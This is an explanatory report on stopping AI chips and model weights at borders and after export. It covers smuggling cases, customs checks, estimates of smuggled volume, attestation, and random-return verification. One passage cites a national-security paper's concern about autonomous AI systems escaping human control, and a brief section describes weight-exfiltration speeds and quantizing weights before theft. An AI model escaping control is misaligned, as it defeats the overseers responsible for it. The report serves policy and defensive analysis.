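# Stopping AI systems at borders and in transfer: what can be intercepted, what can be inspected, and why copied models are hard to contain

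## What moves when an AI system moves

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent consists of parts that different companies make and often keep in different countries. The central part is a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the model produces useful output. The developer then stores the weights as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The hardware is usually a server full of AI chips, processors for training and running large models.

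AI systems can spread in several ways. A company can ship chips abroad, someone can copy the weights, a customer can rent access over the internet, and a rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. A measure that works against one of these can be useless against another. For example, an X-ray machine at a port may reveal a crate of servers, but it can't detect someone downloading the weights.

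### Moving and copying

A seller who ships a chip no longer has it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips as excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and rivalrous, because one party's use leaves less capacity for everyone else. Data and algorithms lose both properties once they are published, since people can keep copying and resharing them at almost no cost, even after the original host takes them down. The same is true of a file of model weights. Seizing a chip keeps it from the buyer, but if an officer seizes a drive with a copied model on it, the sender still has the original and may have sent other copies.

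Most of the sizes below come from two documents. One is a product guide from the computer maker Lenovo for a rack with 72 Nvidia AI chips. The other is *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually full inventory because the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released nearly everything behind its family of six models. The replacement times are rough, and for parts that can be copied, they assume that the person replacing them has no copy.

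| Part | Size | Does the sender lose it? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 29 kg for a tray of four chips | Yes | Months, if a factory has capacity |
| Weights | 758 GB for the largest K2-Horizon model | No | Weeks to months of training |
| Code | 17 repositories, usually tiny beside the weights | No | Months of engineering, or minutes if a public version exists |
| Training data | 21.6 TB for the K2-Horizon family | No | Months of collecting and generating text |
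| Remote access | Kilobytes for a typical request | No, though the provider gives up some capacity | Minutes, if another provider sells the same service |
| Answers | About 4 MB of text per million tokens (word fragments) | No | As long as it takes to ask again |

Hardware is the only part of an AI system with a weight and shape that customs officers can look for. Lenovo's full cabinet is 2.3 meters tall, holds 18 trays and draws about 135 kilowatts, so its buyer needs a building with the right power supply and liquid cooling. A similar rack, the GB200 NVL72, weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar. But smugglers can ship the trays separately. A single tray is less than 5 centimeters high and takes up about as much floor space as a large suitcase.

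The K2-Horizon training data is nearly thirty times the size of the largest model's weights. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need the data, because the weights already contain what the model learned from it. Weights can also exist in many versions and places. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints of its largest model, snapshots from successive points in training, and during training a scheduled job copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Anyone trying to catch an unauthorized copy has to distinguish it from routine copying like this.

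Remote access can mean renting chips to run one's own software, or paying to use a model that someone else runs. In both cases the provider keeps the hardware and can close the customer's account. Closing accounts is an effective way to restrict access to a closed-weight model, whose weights stay on the machines of the developer and its partners. It is much less effective for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, because a customer turned away by one provider can go to another. For example, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) found seven providers already selling access to it through one marketplace, most of them at $15 per million tokens of output.

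At $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $15,000 and fill about 4 GB, less than many phones store in photographs. Distillation means training another model on such answers so that it gains some of the first model's abilities. A provider cannot easily prevent this, because the answers are the product it sells.

### How large a model file is

The size of a model file depends on the number of parameters and the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the file uses for each parameter. Sixteen bits is two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits each. A parameter can take 65,536 different values with 16 bits, 256 with 8 bits, and 16 with 4 bits. Rounding the parameters to a coarser set of values is called quantization.

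| Bits per parameter | File size, one trillion parameters | Time over a 10 Gbit/s link | Time over a 100 Mbit/s home connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours |

These times assume that the file has the whole connection to itself. Even the 2 TB version fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Lenovo's tray takes storage sticks of up to 7.68 TB, each with room for three copies. Transfers are faster still inside a data center. The servers that trained K2-Horizon can each send 3.2 terabits per second to neighboring servers, enough to transfer 2 TB in five seconds. Training needs that speed, so the practical place for a speed limit is the data center's external connection.

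Real models come close to this arithmetic. According to Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters and takes up 1.03 TB at 8 bits, while its successor, K2 Thinking, takes up 594 GB at 4 bits. Files at 4 bits are typically larger than the arithmetic predicts, because the formats also store scaling factors and developers tend to leave some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Moonshot's newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number, but the download is only 1.56 TB because Moonshot trained it for 4-bit weights, as Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page explains. That is smaller than the example's file at 16 bits, even though K3 has nearly three times as many parameters.

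Quantization only slightly reduces a model's quality. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of another large model on eleven tests. The average score fell from 78.95 to 78.19, while the memory needed to run the model fell from 646 GB to 370 GB. A thief can therefore shrink a model to 4 bits before moving it and lose little quality, and defenders who assume the 16-bit size will overestimate the transfer time by a factor of four. The smaller model also needs less hardware at its destination. One developer ran K2 Thinking on two Apple desktop computers at about 15 tokens per second, which is enough for one patient user, though serving thousands still takes racks of AI chips.

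### Encryption and attestation

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a short secret number, so that without the key the contents look like random noise. The RAND research organization's list of security controls for AI systems recommends encrypting weights both at rest, on a disk, and in transit, over a network. A thief who copies only the encrypted file gets 2 TB of noise, but one who also steals the key, which is typically 32 bytes long, has the model. Chips normally calculate with unscrambled numbers, so a running model's weights are readable somewhere in memory. RAND's list also includes hashes and digital signatures, which expose tampering but don't prevent copying. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes.

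Attestation lets someone remotely check a chip's identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware takes hashes of the software it loads. The person checking sends a random number, and the chip returns it with the hashes, signed with its secret key. The signature shows that the answer comes from a genuine chip, the random number shows that the answer is not a replay, and the hashes show whether anyone has changed the software. Lenovo's rack supports a version of this through a standard security component. Attestation alone does not reveal where a chip is, and it stops nothing unless a failed check has consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes one such consequence, in which chips would stop working unless they regularly renewed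 a cryptographic permission.

### When to stop a transfer, and what for

Every transfer has a departure, a transit and an arrival. For a chip, departure is the sale, when a government can require an export license, which is permission for a particular buyer, place or use. In transit, customs officers can open the crate, which may pass through a third country. After arrival, inspectors or a tracking system can check whether the chip is in the data center that the buyer named. A model's weights go through the same stages faster. At departure, the developer can limit how much data leaves its servers, but publishing the weights removes any chance to act at this stage. In transit, the file is one stream of internet traffic among millions, or it is on a drive in somebody's luggage. After arrival, running the model requires chips with enough memory, so hardware controls can also hold back people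 who have copied a model.

People who try to stop transfers may want to prevent them, delay them or trace them. Delay can be nearly as good as prevention. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) sorts thefts of weights by speed (exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of its owner's systems). A fast theft is over before any person can react. One that takes days or weeks gives security staff time to notice and cut it off. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and the far larger K3 a year later, so a thief who needed that year to copy a model of K2's generation would have ended up with an outdated one. Delay does less against misuse, because an old model that can help someone do harm can still do so after a better one appears.

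Tracing is a precaution in case a transfer succeeds. Serial numbers, shipping records and access logs can show who sent what to whom. That may close a smuggling route, send someone to prison or deter others, but it does not bring back a copied file.

### Who wants transfers stopped, and who objects

States mostly want to protect an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them, and they want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Developers want to protect property, since someone who copies the weights gets the result of training without paying for it. Other people worry about misuse or loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues share these worries, and describe terrorists who use AI to create biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and autonomous systems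 that escape human control.

These groups can tolerate different amounts of leakage. A state that wants to stay ahead of a rival still gains if it stops nine chip shipments out of ten. Someone who fears that people will use a model to help build a weapon gains much less from stopping nine copies out of ten, because anyone who holds the tenth can copy it again.

Open-source developers and their allies object to restrictions on published weights. In July 2026, while the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI joined within days even though they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight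 AI* (2026), while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not. By early August the letter had 235 signatories. They argue, among other things, that closed models are not inherently safe either, because outsiders can breach or misuse them, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). That is fair, but a developer that discovers a breach of a closed model can still change its systems, and it cannot do this with weights it has published. In the text on Microsoft's website, the signatories accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies.

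Chip sellers have objected on commercial and technical grounds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export curbs hand the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The technical objection has since weakened considerably. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the tracking bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could comply with such rules. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan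 Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

Importing countries have a different reason to object. They can lose access to chips because of what some customers do with them. On November 17, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced limits on advanced chip exports to parts of Southeast Asia, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that Chinese companies had been using computing power in those countries to train AI models. Limits on a whole country also affect local companies and universities that have no Chinese customers.

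## Finding AI chips at ports and airports

An export rule covers every shipment of a controlled chip, but customs officers open only a small share of the crates that pass through a port or airport. The smugglers that Malaysian, Taiwanese and US authorities have described since late 2025 mostly relied on their crates not being opened. They gave the servers a dull description and a false destination, and sent them through places where officers had little reason to look.

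### From purchase order to open crate

A shipment of AI servers begins with an order to a server maker, which asks who will use the machines and where. A smuggler has to lie if the true answer would require an export license. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which, according to US prosecutors, a man from Atlanta ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. About 600 of them contained chips that needed a license for China, and the paperwork named buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. US authorities arrested one suspect in March 2026, and two others surrendered. If the allegations are right, refusing the first order stopped far more servers than the 102 that Malaysian customs seized in its two large cases of 2026.

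A freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others) usually files the customs declaration, which gives a description of the goods, their tariff code, value and weight, and the countries of origin and destination. The tariff codes that countries share distinguish computers from computer parts but not AI servers from ordinary ones, so an officer may be unsure whether the goods need a permit even when the declaration is honest. A smuggler can also use a description that is close to the truth, such as "computer components", which fits many harmless shipments too.

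Customs departments mostly choose what to open by risk. Software compares each declaration with the history of the sender and forwarder, the route and the declared value, and officers add tips from police, manufacturers and foreign governments. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has for years estimated that authorities screen less than 2 percent of the world's shipping containers. That figure covers sea freight, but servers often travel by air. It is also an average, and a tip can make inspection of a particular crate almost certain.

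| Check | What an officer can learn | How smugglers get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | Sender, buyer, route, declared goods and value | Vague descriptions and front companies |
| Weighing the crate | Whether the weight fits the description | Declaring the servers as other heavy equipment |
| X-ray image | Shapes and densities, so roughly what kind of object is inside | Declaring the servers as other electronics |
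| Opening the crate | Labels, serial numbers and the number of chips | New labels, or serial numbers copied from other machines |
| Switching the server on | The chip model, read from the chip itself | Difficult, but the check needs power, time and a technician |

X-rays are most useful when the contents look nothing like the declared goods. On June 10, 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 4,760 vape cartridges, suspected of containing methamphetamine, inside computer casings that the sender had declared as spare parts, according to Malay Mail. Liquid-filled cartridges look out of place in an X-ray of a computer, but a server declared as computer components looks roughly as expected, and the image won't show which chips are under its metal heat sinks.

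Officers learn more by opening the crate, because they can ask the manufacturer who bought the machine with a given serial number. But the serial number is often on a sticker, which can be copied. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to a US House committee, cited a finding by The Information that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. A chip's built-in secret key is much harder to copy, so attestation could confirm a server's identity, but only if someone connects the server and runs the check.

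### Free trade zones and transshipment

A free trade zone is an area, often beside a port or airport, where companies can unload, store and reload goods without paying import duty, because the goods don't formally enter the local market. Officers can still search the warehouses, but they have less reason to because the goods bring in no duty and will soon leave. Slow inspections can also drive business to a rival hub.

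Transshipment, which means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, makes it harder to see the whole journey. Officials in the exporting country see a sale to a permitted buyer, while officials in the third country see goods passing through to somewhere else. When the servers leave the third country, they may have a new box, a new description and a new sender.

Singapore's police ran into this problem when they investigated Megaspeed, a local cloud company. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the machines entering the Singapore market. The police couldn't tell from declarations made in Singapore whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, so they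 asked the US and other governments for records.

In February 2026, a year into the investigation, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses related to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. The ministry complained that the server maker Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, although the company told reporters that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

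The investigation into Megaspeed continues. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist over allegations that it had diverted chips to China (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Diversion means sending a controlled item to a buyer, place or use other than the authorized one.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its prosecutors can charge people who lied to a supplier. Between February 2025 and July 2026, they charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud by false representation. The four companies were allegedly linked to server exports to Malaysia, and the authorities seized $56 million in assets, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026).

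### The Kuala Lumpur seizures

In 2025, under pressure from the United States, Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export advanced AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may be used for restricted activities must also notify the trade ministry at least 30 days in advance. Smugglers are unlikely to give notice, but the rule gives officers legal grounds to seize servers that are only passing through Malaysia.

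On June 5, 2026, officers inspected a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur airport's free trade zone and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers had arrived by air, and the sender had declared them as "computer components," with Malaysia as a transit destination. The airport's customs director, Zulkifli Muhammad, said they were bound for another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit ($12.93 million, according to Reuters' *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026).

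On October 15, officers found another 30 servers in the zone, worth RM49.5 million and falsely declared as electronic components. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another. Zulkifli's successor, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said customs suspected the same network as in June, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. She said customs had linked the network to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments alone add up to RM102.4 million.

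The second shipment had fewer than half as many servers but was worth almost as much. Servers in the June shipment were worth about $180,000 each, and those in the October shipment about $400,000. DigiTimes reported in July 2025 that Chinese sellers were asking $420,000 to $490,000 for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about 50 percent above the standard price. The October servers may have held chips of that generation or newer, and the June servers older ones. Customs has not named the chips, so this is only a guess from the price.

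Customs was still investigating both cases when it announced them. Officials called in a Malaysian company each time, and AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips* reported no arrests in the October case as of October 28. Officials did not name China as the destination. Zulkifli declined to give further details of the June case, so it is unclear whether officers acted on a tip or found the servers in a routine search. A routine find would be more encouraging, because it would suggest that inspections can catch smugglers whom nobody has reported.

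### Cases in Taiwan and the United States

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, arrested three people in May 2026 and seized 50 Super Micro servers that had false documents. The servers were reportedly going to Hong Kong through Japan, and the authorities said an earlier batch had got through. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China* calls the route surprising, because Japan is known for strict customs enforcement. That reputation can help smugglers, though, if it makes officers elsewhere less suspicious of cargo bound for Japan.

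Operation Gatekeeper, a US case, involved more hardware. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Authorities seized more than $50 million worth across the whole operation.

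Prosecutors also charged two men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whose cases had not reached a verdict when the department last updated its account in January 2026. Prosecutors allege that buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the US or in countries that needed no license. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN," and the export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped devise a story to get equipment released after federal officers detained it.

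The largest case began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The department's release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes an alleged conspiracy to divert US-assembled servers to China. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, which traveled from the US to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

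Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, roughly 20 times the value of the two Kuala Lumpur seizures. Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the machines at the buyer's sites, so the group allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas. According to the indictment, the group used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the replicas.

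Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In July, *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (Börse Express, 2026) gave November 2 as his trial date, but in mid-November Mint still described the allegations as unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

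| Case | Seized | Allegedly shipped or ordered | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, June 2026 | 72 servers, RM52.9 million | No figure | Under investigation |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 2026 | 30 servers, RM49.5 million | No figure | Under investigation, no arrests as of October 28 |
| Taiwan, May 2026 | 50 servers | An earlier batch of unknown size | Three arrests |
| Operation Gatekeeper | More than $50 million in chips | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
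| Super Micro | No figure | $2.5 billion in orders | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared in court |

US prosecutors continue to bring new cases. About a week before Constantin's report, they charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling to China. Its median estimate for the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

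Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. One covers chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. It starts from indictments and news reports about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, and excludes attempts known to have failed. The researchers lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000.

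The other estimate is based on chip sales inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and arrived at a median of 700,000. Both estimates used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs.

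Other researchers got results of the same order. CNAS (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and single-card listings around 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their estimate to 2025.

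| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's own two estimates also share some cases, so averaging them probably makes the final range too narrow. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. The missing chips may not be in China, and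 Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

Nvidia has not accepted that smuggling happens on this scale. Its critics say it insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. After the Super Micro indictment, the company called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. It said that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective." In May 2026 it added that its own checks had led to prosecutions. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that Super Micro had to run its own company and that he hoped it would improve its compliance.

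The lack of official support must be a nuisance for buyers, especially with the newest liquid-cooled racks, but it has not stopped sales. DigiTimes found Chinese sellers openly advertising B200 servers on social media, with testing and after-sales service included. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips within China is not illegal.

### Why seizure totals say little about enforcement

The seizures are tiny compared with these estimates. If each of the 152 servers seized in Malaysia and Taiwan held eight chips, and each chip was worth between 1 H100-equivalent (an H100) and 2.5 (a B200 in Epoch AI's figures), the servers held about 1,200 to 3,000 H100-equivalents. The chips seized in Operation Gatekeeper add another 2,000, if their dollar value is converted at about $25,000 per H100. The total is roughly 3,200 to 5,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median. This is only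 a rough comparison, because the list of seizures is incomplete and most of them happened after the period that the estimate covers.

Even a complete list wouldn't show how well enforcement works, because the number of chips seized depends on both how many smugglers send and what share officers catch. If officers seize 1,000 chips in a year, they may have caught 10 percent of 10,000 or 1 percent of 100,000. If they seize 2,000 the next year, inspections may have improved, or smugglers may have sent twice as many chips. If seizures fall, smugglers may have given up or found a better route. Tom's Hardware suggests that crackdowns in Singapore and Malaysia have pushed smugglers to look for other routes, which may be why the Taiwanese servers were going through Japan.

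The number of chips smuggled also depends on demand. In April 2025 the US began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, according to a Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI. Seizures could have risen in those months even if customs officers worked exactly as before.

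Detection rates are a poor substitute for interception rates. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25 percent is for the share of diversion that eventually comes to light, often long after the chips have arrived. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. In the Florida case that Gerut describes, investigators intercepted only some of the shipments they detected. Prosecutors say that 400 A100 chips reached China before law enforcement stopped two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

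Customs departments could better estimate how common smuggled AI servers are by opening some shipments at random. If officers opened 300 random crates and found no undeclared AI servers, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 crates contained any. Smuggled servers are probably far rarer in general cargo, so officers would have to sample mainly from crates declared as computers or electronic parts. The Malaysian announcements give the number of servers found, but not the number of crates that officers opened and found nothing wrong with.

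Prices in China can also be used to estimate how many shipments smugglers lose. At a markup of 50 percent, a smuggler who loses one shipment in three still recovers the full cost of the hardware, as two-thirds of the goods sell for one and a half times what they cost. Smugglers also have to pay for transport, brokers and front companies, and they expect a profit. Since they stay in business at this markup, they probably lose well under a third of their shipments. Customs would therefore have to seize many more servers to make smuggling unprofitable. Prison sentences may deter people sooner, because the export-control conspiracy charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years.

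### When the importing country blocks the chips

China has also stopped US chips at its own border, including some that the US had approved for export. The US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of it. By May 2026 the White House had cleared the more powerful H200 for export, but Chinese customs officials had instructions to block it. They had also recently received orders to block a gaming chip, the RTX 5090D V2, according to Tom's Hardware.

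An importing government has some advantages over an exporting one. It has authority over the buyer and can tell large companies not to order the chips. Legal sales are also easy to find because the seller has no reason to disguise them. Before the US restricted the H20, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, and smuggling could not easily sustain trade on that scale.

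Chinese officers looking for falsely declared servers face the same difficulties as officers in Kuala Lumpur, and it is unclear how hard the Chinese officers try. Some US companies and experts argue that Beijing doesn't want its industry to depend on American technology. Many Chinese companies still want the chips, and blocking legal imports could lead some of these companies to buy from smugglers again. Epoch AI found that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted its H20 restrictions, but it could not tell whether demand recovered after China moved to keep the H20 out.

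## Checking where chips are after export

Customs officers see exported chips once, but the chips can run for years, and their owner can move or sell them at any time. In late 2026, Bloomberg found servers in a Shanghai data center with chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that they had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET.

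Catching this kind of diversion requires checking on the chips after delivery. In the US, this is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks, six of them concerning a chip's location, that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year.

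| Check | Rating | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Travel and staff time for every visit | Staged equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Less than visits, after installation | Faked video |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Staff time on both sides | Faked video |
| Random return requests | High | Shipping, plus storage and trained staff at embassies | Needs a registry of chips and owners |
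| Delay-based location verification | High | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Works only when the chip is running and online |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Document review, partly automated | Forged papers |

A high rating means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would find the check hard to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgment, not the result of tests.

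### Visits and video

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping records and the names of the people who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies to BIS.

A matching sticker proves little, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case show. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines work and look for tampering with the labels. Inspectors should also check their hosts' identities, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They could also use attestation to verify the identity of a sample of chips, but this takes longer.

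Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has license applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show what a site holds now. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring inventory records, as BIS did for companies in its Data Center Validated End User program, which had to report twice a year. BIS abolished that program in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Inspectors can still catch a crude fraud without a full list or a check of serial numbers, such as 10,000 chips supposedly installed in a building with room for 1,000.

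Checking by video is cheaper. In one version, the data center installs fixed cameras that are authenticated cryptographically and stamp each recording with the time and place. Each camera is in view of another, so anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor chooses the route and which racks to open. The auditor may also ask the employee to hold up a code to show that the video is live, but that test will get weaker as AI systems get better at generating video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded objects, so that anyone cheating would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

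An auditor who finds every chip in a declared data center, whether by visit or by video, still learns nothing about an undeclared one. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem in the 1980s, when it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons program.

### Random return requests

BIS could have owners send in some of their chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. It would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner to fetch the chip from another country first.

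Data centers already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, where engineers replaced about five chips (0.45 percent) per year. BIS could also lend owners a spare chip. Returning newer hardware would be more awkward, because four chips may share a 29 kg tray that the owner has to send whole.

A small number of random requests can reveal that chips have been diverted. Suppose that smugglers have diverted 5 percent of the chips. Each request then has a 95 percent chance of picking a chip that is still in place. The chance that all of 60 requests do so is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, so the chance of finding at least one diverted chip is about 95 percent.

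| Share of chips diverted | Requests needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

The total number of chips hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sixty requests work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

The calculation assumes that BIS has a complete registry and draws from it at random. It also assumes that owners can't return a diverted chip in time or pass off another chip as the missing one. If they could do this for half of the diverted chips, 60 requests would have only a 78 percent chance of finding one. Avellar and Grunewald warn that embassy staff would need training to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. The calculation also assumes that honest owners always meet the deadline. If 1 percent of them missed it, the chance of at least one false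 alarm in 60 requests would be more than 40 percent, so a missing chip would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove smuggling.

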